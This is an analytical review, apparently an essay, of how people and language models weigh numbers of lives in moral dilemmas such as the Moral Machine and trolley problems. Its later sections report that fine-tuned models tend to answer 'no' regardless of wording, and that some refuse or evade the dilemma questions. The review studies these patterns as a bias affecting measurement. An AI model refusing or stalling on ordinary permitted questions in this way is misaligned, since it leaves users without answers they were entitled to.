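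Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (2015) describes research by psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James. People in the research predicted that reading about more deaths would make them sadder, but those who read the news did not react that way. Predicted reactions may therefore show more scope sensitivity than actual ones. Language models are mostly asked for something closer to a prediction.

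Compassion fade is a decline in concern and help as the number of people in need grows. According to *Compassion Fade*, it may begin with the second person in danger. One of the paper's studies tested whether this also happens with deaths. In it, 559 University of Oregon students read about a derailed train carrying a toxic chemical and judged two emergency plans. The researchers expected the students to be most averse to the death of a single identified person, and they report that their findings extended to losses. The students made hypothetical choices for course credit, so the results are better evidence of people's judgments than of what they give up to help.

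The best-known evidence that one person can matter more than many is the identifiable victim effect, in which people give more to one described person than to a group described by statistics. Jenni and Loewenstein examined four possible causes and concluded that the main one was that rescuing an identified victim saves a large share of the people at risk. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, participants who had just earned $5 gave a charity an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people short of food.

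Other researchers have not found so large an effect. Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects in a 2016 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.10. At that size, only 54% of donors to a statistical group give less than the average donor to an identified victim. Maier, Wong and Feldman then reanalysed the same literature and found signs of publication bias. They also ran a preregistered replication of the 2007 experiments, committing to their analysis in advance, and found no effect among about 1,000 participants.

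The replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original. It is weaker evidence against an effect of d = 0.10, because an experiment needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The replication also used hypothetical donations, whereas participants in 2007 donated money they had just been paid. The effect is probably small or absent in general, though it could be larger in particular settings.

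But the null result doesn't show that people are sensitive to numbers, because the participants gave about as much for one girl as for millions of people. Researchers studying the identifiable victim effect disagree about whether giving falls as the number of victims grows, but neither side's results show it growing in proportion to need. Slovic writes that his account needs further testing, particularly of how images, feelings and sensitivity to numbers are related. The evidence for diminishing sensitivity is much stronger than the evidence for collapse.

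### Whether a flat curve is a mistake

Many writers treat weak responses to the number of lives at stake as a bias. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, for instance, compares the biases that stop people from doing the most good with those that stop them from making the most money. The usual standard for calling these responses biased is that value should rise in proportion to the number of lives, which seems to follow if every life counts equally.

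This argument has a hidden premise, that the value of saving somebody doesn't depend on how many other people are saved. Without it, treating everybody alike doesn't guarantee a straight line. A judge whose value curve is a square root can also treat everybody alike, since swapping one person in a group for another never changes the group's value. The premise is plausible, and rejecting it has odd results. If a ferry sinks and one large ship rescues all 100 passengers, the rescue is worth 10 points on the square-root curve. If 100 fishing boats had each rescued one passenger, and the judge had scored the boats separately, the total would be 100 points. The same people are alive in both cases, so the 90-point difference is hard to justify.

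The premise can fail for losses large enough to threaten a whole community, which is why Slovic allows for a curve that bends upwards. But aversion to catastrophes can conflict with fairness, as Rheinberger and Treich point out. Consider a village of 100 people choosing between a plan that will certainly kill one particular villager and a plan with a 1% chance of killing everybody. Both cause one death on average. Somebody who is especially averse to catastrophes will choose the first plan, although it places the whole risk on one person and the second spreads it equally. Aversion to catastrophes makes the curve for deaths steeper as the numbers grow, so it can't justify a curve that flattens.

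The philosopher John Taurek made a more radical objection in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his main example, a man called David will die unless he takes all of a drug, and five other people will die unless each of them gets a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin, giving all six people an equal chance of survival. He denies that five deaths are worse than one in any sense that everybody has reason to care about. He argues that each outcome is worse only for the people who die in it, and that nobody suffers the combined loss of five lives.

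Taurek also argues from the case where David owns the drug. Most people would allow David to keep it and save himself. Taurek thinks David would have to give it away if the deaths of five people were simply a worse outcome than his own. He concludes that other people aren't required to save the greater number either.

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He argues that people may be allowed to give their own survival extra weight, so we can't work out what a stranger with no personal stake should do from the fact that David may keep his own drug. Parfit also denies that a loss has to fall on a single person to be greater. He thinks a stranger treats people equally by giving the same weight to saving each of them, so five people have five claims to David's one, and the stranger should save the five.

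Parfit's reply seems right to most people who consider cases such as five lives against one, and Taurek's position is hard to accept when the choice is between a million lives and one. But Taurek's view shows that a person can ignore numbers on principle. Someone who followed it would save the larger group 50% of the time, whether the choice was five against one or 104 against 100. A logarithmic judge would come close to 50% only in the second case. People in the bird study presumably had no objection in principle to saving more birds.

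People can also choose to save the larger group without adding up lives. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon accept that the greater number should be saved, and have defended versions of the idea that a person's claim on one side balances a person's claim on the other, with anyone left over breaking the tie. Someone following this rule chooses like the judge in the rescue boat example who checks only which number is bigger. The rule doesn't measure how much better the larger rescue is, so it can't settle whether saving four more people is worth a crew member's hand.

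## Sparing more people in Moral Machine scenarios

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should kill. Visitors have made about 40 million of these choices, and since 2023 researchers have put the same kind of dilemma to dozens of language models. Many of the models spare the larger group more consistently than the visitors do. The published results reveal little about the shape of any model's value curve, though, because they use a single average to summarize how numbers affect its choices.

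### The car with failed brakes

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills the other. Each group has one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors click on the outcome they think is better and can't rate the two as equal. The deaths in each outcome are certain, so the experiment can't show how people weigh probabilities.

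The Moral Machine website varies nine factors. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or large, and high or low social status. A session of 13 dilemmas has two on each of these six factors and one chosen at random. The other three factors vary in every dilemma: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is in the car or crossing the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

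To build a dilemma about numbers, the software picks one to four characters, puts a copy of each on both sides, and then adds extra characters to one side. For example, one side might have a man and a girl, and the other a man, a girl and a doctor. The two groups therefore differ only in the extra characters and in the three factors that vary in every dilemma. But the software draws the extras from all 20 character types, including a dog and a cat, so a single extra character is a pet 10% of the time, and the larger group doesn't always contain more people.

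The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how much a factor changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. For numbers, it is the share of larger groups that visitors spare minus the share of smaller groups. Every dilemma about numbers has one of each and the visitor spares exactly one, so if P is the share of dilemmas in which the larger group survives,

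AMCE = P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1

An AMCE of 0 means the size of the group makes no difference, 1 means the larger group always survives, and −1 means the smaller group always does. An AMCE of 0.5 means the larger group survives 75% of the time. Awad and colleagues estimate it with a linear regression, weighted because the website shows dilemmas without traffic signals more often than the others.

Among the nine factors, the number of lives has the second-largest effect on human choices, behind sparing humans over pets and just ahead of sparing the young. Its human AMCE lies between the 0.49 for sparing the young and the 0.6 that *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives for species. Visitors spare the larger group in roughly 75% to 80% of these dilemmas, and the preference is stronger in countries with individualistic cultures. Japan has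 the weakest preference of the 130 countries compared, at 0.374 according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), but visitors there still spare the larger group 69% of the time.

Awad and colleagues also plot the effect separately for one, two, three and four extra characters. The effect for two extra characters matches the overall average. If each extra character had raised the effect by the same amount, the average would fall halfway between the effects for two and three, so the later characters seem to add less than the earlier ones. This is weak evidence that people value each additional life less, because the chance of sparing the larger group can't exceed 100% and must level off even for someone who counts every life equally.

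### What the models choose

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) replaced the Moral Machine's pictures with text. Takemoto generated 50,000 dilemmas, each stating who would die and who would survive in both outcomes, and the models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". He tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google and Llama 2 from Meta, but gave GPT-4 only 10,000 dilemmas because of the cost. GPT-4 favoured the larger group more strongly than people do, while PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller one.

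Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52 models, giving most of them 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas each. The table lists the models' AMCEs for sparing more people beside the human figures, along with the share of larger groups spared that each AMCE implies. A number such as 8B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Who chooses | AMCE for more characters | Larger group spared |
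|---|---|---|
| Website visitors, all countries | 0.49 to about 0.6 | 75–80% |
| Website visitors, Japan | 0.37 | 69% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | about 1.0 | nearly always |
| GPT-4 versions (OpenAI) | above 0.9 | above 95% |
| Mistral, Command R+ | 0.9 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | above 0.8 | above 90% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.7 | 85% |
| Gemini versions (Google) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70–90% |
| Llama versions except 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60–95% |
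| Llama 3.1 8B, PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Google) | −0.4 | 30% |

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Most of the strongest commercial models tested were more decisive than people. Three of the four models that favoured the smaller group were small open models, but size alone can't explain this, because Llama models with only one and three billion parameters favoured the larger group.

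A negative AMCE may come from a mistake rather than a preference for saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain choices in which it had sacrificed the larger group, it often answered, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." It gave the same reason in dilemmas where the groups were the same size. A model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer, but this one doesn't express a wish to save fewer people. PaLM 2 and the small Gemma 2 models also spared humans over pets, so they hadn't just confused the group that dies with the group that survives. Any mistake seems to have been specific to numbers. The text lists characters by type, as in "two elderly men and an elderly woman", so a model has to add them up to compare the groups.

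### Whether people are really less decisive

The human figure used for comparison with the models is probably too high. In Takemoto's chart, the marker for people shows the effect of four extra characters, while the main marker for each model averages the effects of one to four. Ahmad and Takemoto give the human AMCE for numbers as 0.6 in some passages and 0.7 in others. If species has an effect of 0.6 and numbers rank behind it, the average for numbers can't be 0.7, so the higher figure may also be the effect of four extra characters. GPT-4o, which they describe as close to people at 0.7, would then favor sparing more people more strongly than the average visitor does.

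The mix of dilemmas may also make the gap look smaller than it is. According to the supplement to the 2018 paper, the software first chooses the number of matched characters and then the number of extras that will still fit. This would give one extra character in 52% of the dilemmas about numbers and four in only 6%. But Awad and colleagues report almost equal counts for one, two, three and four extras, about 1.5 million each, so the human data don't follow that procedure. If Takemoto's dilemmas do follow it, the models faced more dilemmas with a small difference in numbers. A judge who gives each additional life the same value and saves five people over one 90% of the time would have an AMCE of 0.56 with the human mix and 0.42 with the mix the procedure would produce.

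Other differences make the models look more decisive than they would in a fair comparison. Visitors saw pictures and could click for a written description, while the models always read one. Awad and colleagues found larger effects when visitors had seen the description. A lower temperature also makes a model choose its preferred option more often. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, ran Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.4, as Takemoto had, and the GPT models at 1. If a model's probability of sparing the larger group is 70% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.4 raises that probability to 89% and the AMCE from 0.4 to 0.79.

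Refusals matter less for most of these models. Takemoto dropped answers that didn't choose a case, about 5% of GPT-4's answers. Counting them as random 50/50 choices would lower an AMCE of 0.9 only to 0.86. Llama 2 gave no clear choice in about 20% of the dilemmas, so the same correction would cut any AMCE by a fifth. Its 13-billion-parameter version hardly ever gave a valid answer, and Takemoto left it out.

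The biggest problem is that the human AMCE averages the choices of millions of people who disagree. This weakens Takemoto's suggestion that models lean towards more uncompromising decisions than humans. Suppose half the visitors always save the larger group, and the other half always let the car go straight on, a rule that Awad and colleagues mention as one a visitor might adopt. Going straight on saves the larger group half the time, so visitors save it 75% of the time overall and the AMCE is 0.5, although every visitor follows a rule as rigidly as o1-mini does. A session contains only two dilemmas about numbers, so researchers could check how consistent individuals are only for visitors who played many sessions.

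Many models spare the larger group more often than people do in aggregate, but they may be no more consistent than a typical individual. Forcing a choice may also exaggerate the preferences of both models and people. Takemoto notes that many people choose a neutral option when similar dilemmas offer one.

### Why overall distance hides the effect of numbers

Most of this research reports a single distance between a model and people across all nine factors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their AMCEs. If the human AMCE for numbers is 0.6, models with AMCEs of 0.9 and 0.3 are equally far from it, although the first nearly always spares the larger group and the second spares it only 65% of the time.

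Ahmad and Takemoto's results show that a model can be close to people overall but far from them on the number of lives. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest to people overall, at a distance of 0.6, yet the GPT-4 versions were among the most extreme models on numbers. The gap on numbers alone makes up at least a quarter of the squared distance. Similarly, o1-mini is closer to people overall than GPT-4o (0.7 versus 0.9 to 1.0) but much further from them on numbers.

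Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, studied 75 model configurations ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is a particular model in a particular mode, so a model that can reason at length before answering may count twice. He found that distance from people falls with size:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Here D is the distance and S the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, and going from the smallest model to the largest cuts the distance by about 56%. Size accounts for half the variation in the logarithm of distance (R² = 0.50). Sizes for commercial models are estimates, because their developers don't publish them. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to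 show.

Models that reason at length made choices closer to people's, mainly when the models were small. The coefficients of Takemoto's regression imply that reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears at around 550 billion.

None of this shows whether larger models give more weight to numbers. A small model could move closer to people because its AMCE for numbers rises from −0.4 to 0.6, because it falls from 1.0 to 0.6, or because its preference about pets changes. In the 2024 data, the small Gemma 2 models reversed the preference for larger groups while a larger one did not, and Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model, was the most extreme on numbers, whereas the full o1 followed GPT-4o. Two reasoning models from one company are too few to show what effect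 reasoning has. Takemoto has published all nine AMCEs for each of the 75 configurations, so anybody could run the same regression on numbers alone. It should use the AMCE itself, since distance from the human value would again treat too much weight on numbers the same as too little.

### Personas and languages

Kim and colleagues tested whether models choose differently when the prompt gives them a persona. They put 10,000 dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, without a persona and with each of 14, such as a man, a person with a PhD or a very religious person. They calculated the distance between the AMCEs for opposite personas.

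Political personas changed GPT-4o's choices most, with a distance of 0.48 between the conservative and progressive personas. Among real visitors, political views made little difference. Much of the change in GPT-4o came from social status, with the conservative persona favouring high-status characters and the progressive one favouring low-status characters. Kim and colleagues list six factors that tended to shift in the same direction in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 whatever the persona, and the number of characters isn't among them. This suggests that a model's persona has little effect on how much weight it gives to numbers, although the list would also leave out a factor that shifted in different directions for different personas.

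The results for Llama 2 are much less reliable. It chose a case in 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but in only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. If a sixth of the 600 or so answers it gave as a very religious person concerned numbers, the AMCE for that persona is based on about 100 choices and has a standard error close to 0.1. The dilemmas it answered may also be unusual.

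There is even less evidence on whether the language of a prompt changes how models weigh numbers of lives. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which Jin and colleagues translated the dilemmas into more than 100 languages to look for cultural bias, and Ahmad and Takemoto cite evidence that a model's moral biases vary with the language of the prompt. That variation could come entirely from how models weigh age, gender or status, so it doesn't show that a model values an extra life more in one language than in another.

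### Separating the difference from the ratio

The Moral Machine puts at most five characters in a group, so the largest contrast is five against one, and the data don't show how a model would choose between 104 people and 100. Even within this range, the average AMCE doesn't show whether a model checks only which group is larger or responds to how much larger it is.

Splitting the AMCE by the number of extra characters helps identify a model that responds only to which group is larger, since its AMCE would be the same for one extra character as for four. The split doesn't show whether value rises linearly or logarithmically with the number of lives, because the ratio between the groups grows along with the difference. Four extra characters always means five against one. One extra can mean two against one, three against two, four against three or five against four, and the average ratio is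 only about 1.5. Linear and logarithmic curves therefore both predict an effect that rises with the number of extra characters.

Researchers could do a better analysis with the existing answers by calculating how often the larger group survives in each of the ten possible pairs of group sizes. The table shows what three judges would do in seven of these pairs if each saved five people over one 90% of the time.

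| Groups | Extra people | Ratio | Straight line | Logarithm | Checks only which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 63% | 72% | 90% |
| 3 or 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 63% | 63% | 90% |
| 4 or 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 or 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 63% | 58% | 90% |
| 4 or 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 75% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 or 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 75% | 67% | 90% |
| 5 or 1 | 4 | 5.00 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers should exclude dilemmas in which an extra character is a pet. They should also jointly estimate the effects of swerving, crossing illegally and riding in the car, because chance could otherwise make one pair of group sizes look different from another.

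Awad and colleagues have published their data, which include about six million records from dilemmas about numbers, so differences of a single percentage point would be easy to detect. There are far fewer data for each language model. If a sixth of a model's 10,000 dilemmas concern numbers and the dilemmas follow the supplement's recipe, the model faced two against one about 100 times and five against four about 420 times. The standard error of the gap between those two pairs would be around 5 points, compared with a predicted gap of 14 for the logarithmic judge. That is just about enough data to detect the predicted gap in one model, and the models with 50,000 dilemmas would give a much clearer result.

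This wouldn't help with the most decisive models, whose choices barely vary. If GPT-4 spares the larger group 95% of the time under the recipe, it must do so in at least 90% of the dilemmas with one extra character. For less decisive models, growing noise would still look like a logarithm.

Legality gets around both problems because it gives the model a reason not to save the larger group, as the crew member's injury does in the rescue boat example. Suppose a judge spares people crossing on green over an equal number crossing on red two-thirds of the time, which is close to the human preference. If the larger group is crossing on red, the straight-line judge in the table would save it 46% of the time, whether the choice is two people against one or five against four. The logarithmic judge would save the larger group 56% of the time with two against one and 40% with five against four. Noise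 that grew with the numbers would move the straight-line judge closer to 50% but never past it, so added noise alone can't explain a model that switches sides.

A judge could also switch sides because it gives less weight to each person who crosses illegally. If a life on red counts for 70% of a life on green, two people on red are worth 1.4 and beat one person on green, while five are worth 3.5 and lose to four, even though value rises in proportion to the number of lives. Using a need to swerve instead would avoid this problem, because it applies to the car rather than to each person in its path. But the human preference for staying on course has an AMCE of only 0.06, too weak to outweigh a single life, so this version would work only for a model with a much stronger preference against swerving than people have.

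The existing data contain few suitable dilemmas for any one model. The larger group can be on red while the smaller is on green only when both are pedestrians and the signals differ, which should happen in fewer than 190 of every 10,000 dilemmas. New dilemmas are easy to write, though, and a text description can include more than five characters per group. A researcher could put 104 adults on red and 100 on green, using only adults so that the model doesn't have to add up different character types.

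## Numbers against the prohibition on killing

A sacrificial dilemma is a choice in which harming one or a few people would save more. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. That person is safe unless the bystander pulls the lever, so saving the five means breaking a rule against killing. The Moral Machine's average obscures this conflict because it combines dilemmas in which saving more people requires swerving with those in which it requires staying on course.

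Researchers call the answer that saves more people utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best total outcome, and the answer that keeps the rule against killing deontological. These labels don't describe the reasons for an answer. A model that refuses to pull the lever may give the number of lives as much weight as one that pulls it, but give the rule more weight.

### Adding up lives or keeping a rule up to a point

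A judge who only adds up outcomes will kill one person whenever this saves more than one. Another judge may also add up outcomes but count the act of killing as an extra harm, equal to ten deaths, for example. A threshold judge follows the rule against killing until the number of lives at stake reaches some level, and then decides by the numbers. Philosophers call this position threshold deontology. An absolutist never breaks the rule.

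The table shows how often each judge would kill one person, assuming that value rises linearly with the number of lives and that noise is set so a judge choosing between two rescues saves five people over one 90% of the time. The threshold judge and the absolutist have no noise, to keep the contrast clear.

| People saved by killing one | Adds up lives | Adds up lives, killing costs ten more | Threshold of 11 | Never kills |
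|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 99% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | nearly 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The usual question, whether to kill one person to save five, distinguishes the judge who only adds up lives, but the other three judges answer it almost identically. Separating them takes larger numbers. Even then, a judge who counts killing as ten extra deaths, and whose answers vary very little at random, will go from acting 0% of the time to 100% at about 11 lives saved, as the threshold judge does. Changing the number of victims helps separate them. If the act would kill five people, the threshold judge still acts once it saves 11. A judge who adds ten deaths once for breaking the rule switches at 15, and a judge who adds ten deaths for each victim switches at 55.

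*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) looked for the number of lives at which people switch to sacrificing themselves. In a driving simulation, participants could hit a group of two to seven adults or steer into a chasm and die. The researchers expected a fixed threshold, and found that people were consistently willing to sacrifice themselves to save five or more. But giving up one's own life doesn't break a rule against killing others. Also, if each participant switched sharply but at a different number, the share choosing self-sacrifice would still rise gradually.

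### Killing one or four to save five

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' choices with votes on the website Absurd Trolley Problems. In the standard case, 73% of about 15.3 million voters would pull the lever to save five people by killing one. In the next dilemma, 68% of 14.6 million voters would pull it to save five by killing four.

Support fell by only five points when the gain shrank from four lives to one. If the 73% in the first case came from a judge who weighed lives linearly and gave noisy answers, that judge would pull the lever 56% of the time in the second case. A noisy judge who weighed lives logarithmically would pull it 53% of the time. The votes look more like a mixture of people with fixed rules. About a quarter won't pull the lever in either case, around two-thirds pull it whenever more people survive, and a small group thinks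 four extra lives justify a killing but one does not. However, the website shows its dilemmas in a set order, so some visitors may have pulled the lever in the second case because they had just pulled it in the first. Its visitors are also not a representative sample. Only 38% of them would sacrifice themselves to save five people, which is hard to reconcile with the driving simulation.

Ding and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to 14 models from six companies, telling each model that it was an ethics expert and must answer "Yes" or "No" without evasion. Their table of choices has 15 columns, because some models appear both with and without reasoning, and every column has a yes to pulling the lever in both cases. If each answer in the second case had been yes with 68% probability, the public's rate, the chance of 15 yeses would be about 0.3%, so the models as a group are more willing than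 the public to kill four people to save five. The table has only one answer per model for each dilemma, so it can't show whether a given model would pull the lever 60% or 99% of the time.

The models were also told to follow particular moral theories. When told to follow deontology, they intervened almost as often across all 27 dilemmas as they did with no theory (63% versus 66%), and in 14% of the deontology answers the explanation contradicted the choice. Ding and colleagues observe that the models went back to weighing outcomes when the stakes were high, even though the deontological prompt forbids harming innocent people. A threshold judge would do the same, but the 27 dilemmas differ in many ways besides the number of lives, so they can't show where such a threshold lies.

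### The same numbers on a footbridge

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley from killing five people is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. *A moral Turing test* notes that people are less willing to sacrifice one person for five here than in the lever case. Models show a similar gap. According to *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), this is the clearest evidence that the models follow familiar patterns of human moral judgment. The same paper found that the models were neither consistently utilitarian nor consistently deontological. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet alternated between utilitarian and deontological answers across 12 dilemmas, several of which involve saving five people.

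A model that pulls the lever but won't push the stranger has a higher switching point for pushing than for pulling. The experiments show only that the switching point for pushing is above five lives. It could be six or a million, or the model might refuse at any number.

Reasoning before answering seldom changes a model's verdict. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios, and most of the other 21 were cases that moral philosophers already dispute. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and in 9% for Qwen3.5, with the other two models in between. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model's verdict also varied across three identical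 requests in up to seven scenarios. The average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

A model that refuses to push the stranger may still give weight to how many people benefit. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured the two attitudes separately with a psychological questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 7. Some statements concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt people for a greater good. Others concern impartial beneficence, the view that people should help strangers as much as they can, even at a cost to themselves. Ordinary people average 3.31 on instrumental harm and 3.65 on impartial beneficence.

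Eleven of the 15 models gave consistent answers about harm, and nine of those scored significantly lower than people. GPT-4 scored 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.53. Most models scored higher than people on beneficence, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower. These are old models, and the statements refer to saving "more people" without giving a number. But the results suggest that models often object more strongly to doing harm than people do, while giving at least as much weight to the total good.

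### When "no" is not a verdict on killing

The most careful comparison with people is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In its first study, 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they usually endorsed doing nothing over acting.

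A second study with 474 people found the omission bias again. It also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* names the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. It gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it.

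A model's tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded can badly distort an estimate of how often it would sacrifice one person. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether to pull the lever, and "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether to leave it alone. A researcher who asks only the first question will report that the model pulls the lever 30% of the time. Asking only the second would give 80%, and the average of the two is 55%.

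Asking both questions doesn't remove the omission bias, because pulling the lever is both an act and a killing. A researcher could separate the two with a dilemma in which upholding the rule against killing requires action, such as stopping a surgeon who is about to kill one patient to save five others. An absolutist would step in, but a judge who merely prefers inaction would not. Cheung and colleagues also found the two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, where killing is rarely at issue. Their comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both biases come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

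The wording of the question matters for GPT-4o as well. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then tried four wordings, asking each 100 times. The original prompt said that the model knew the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

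| Model | Lever: original wording | Lever: full description | Lever: "morally permissible" | Footbridge: original wording | Footbridge: full description | Footbridge: "morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

With the original wording, GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich concludes that the refusals hid a utilitarian default, and attributes them to the request for advice. But the version with a full description also asked for advice, and GPT-4o said "yes" every time, so the request can't be the whole explanation. That 100% is also better evidence that GPT-4o favours pulling the lever than the 99% for the "permissible" wording, because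 somebody may think that a bystander is allowed to pull the lever without thinking that the bystander should.

Himmelreich warns against reading much into the GPT-4o-mini results, because that model answered "yes" in the lever case even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. It answered "yes" to the original question 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, with the same model version and prompt.

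Models can also change their answers when a prompt only draws attention to the benefit. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking moral rules, and 19 usually kept the rule. They then added a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life", without changing the number of people involved. This and two other kinds of added context mostly made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Raising the number saved from five to 500 may therefore change answers partly because the larger number draws more attention to the benefit.

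### Groups of models

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater good, first alone and then in six-round discussions with one or two copies of themselves. In personal dilemmas, where the decision-maker harms the victim directly, as on the footbridge, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as large for groups as for single models. At that ratio, if a model alone rated 30% of such acts at 5 or above, a group would do so for about 44%. In impersonal dilemmas such as the lever, the ratings of groups and single models did not differ significantly.

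Human groups also become more utilitarian, and an earlier experiment traced this to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that model groups instead gave less weight to moral norms or became more impartial, depending on the model. On the curves above, a weaker norm lowers the number at which a judge switches, while greater sensitivity to consequences makes the judge respond more to each extra life. This comparison is only an analogy, because the ratings didn't come from a series of cases with rising numbers of lives. The discussion prompts told the models to work towards a shared judgment and to reconsider their positions if warranted, which may have encouraged some of the shift.

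### Beyond five lives for one

Only one published experiment appears to vary the number of people saved over many levels in sacrificial dilemmas, and it goes no higher than ten people saved for each one sacrificed. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept both text and images, using nine dilemmas, each in eight versions, and seven ratios of lives saved to lives sacrificed, from 1:10 to 10:1.

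When the models read the dilemma as text, most acted more often as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose, following an S-shaped curve. Llama 3.2 90B acted in about 10% of cases when ten people would die to save one, and in about 60% when one would die to save ten. When the models saw the dilemma as a picture, many of the curves flattened, and Llama's rate stayed between 30% and 35% at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B almost never acted on the text version and almost always acted on the picture, whatever the ratio.

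Yang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a rate of 60% mostly means that Llama acted in 60% of the prompts, not that it acted 60% of the time on each one. The S-shaped curve is therefore not evidence that Llama adds up lives, because a model with a sharp threshold in every dilemma would produce the same curve if the thresholds differed between dilemmas. Plotting each dilemma separately would show whether this happened. In the 40% of cases where Llama still refused at ten lives for one, its threshold could be anywhere above ten, or it could have none.

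A better experiment would raise the number saved until the model switches. Doubling it from two reaches a million in 20 questions, and a few more questions between the last refusal and the first acceptance would narrow down the switching point. The researcher would then repeat the series with five victims instead of one, to distinguish the threshold judge from judges who treat killing as an added harm to be outweighed. A trolley can't threaten a million people, so the dilemma would need a different danger, such as a poisoned reservoir, and the same story at every level. The sacrifice should also be certain to kill, since the model might otherwise respond to the chance of harm too. If a model still refuses at a million, it may be an absolutist or have a higher threshold, and the researcher can't distinguish the two with any finite list of questions.

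## Utility curves fitted to forced choices about numbers of lives

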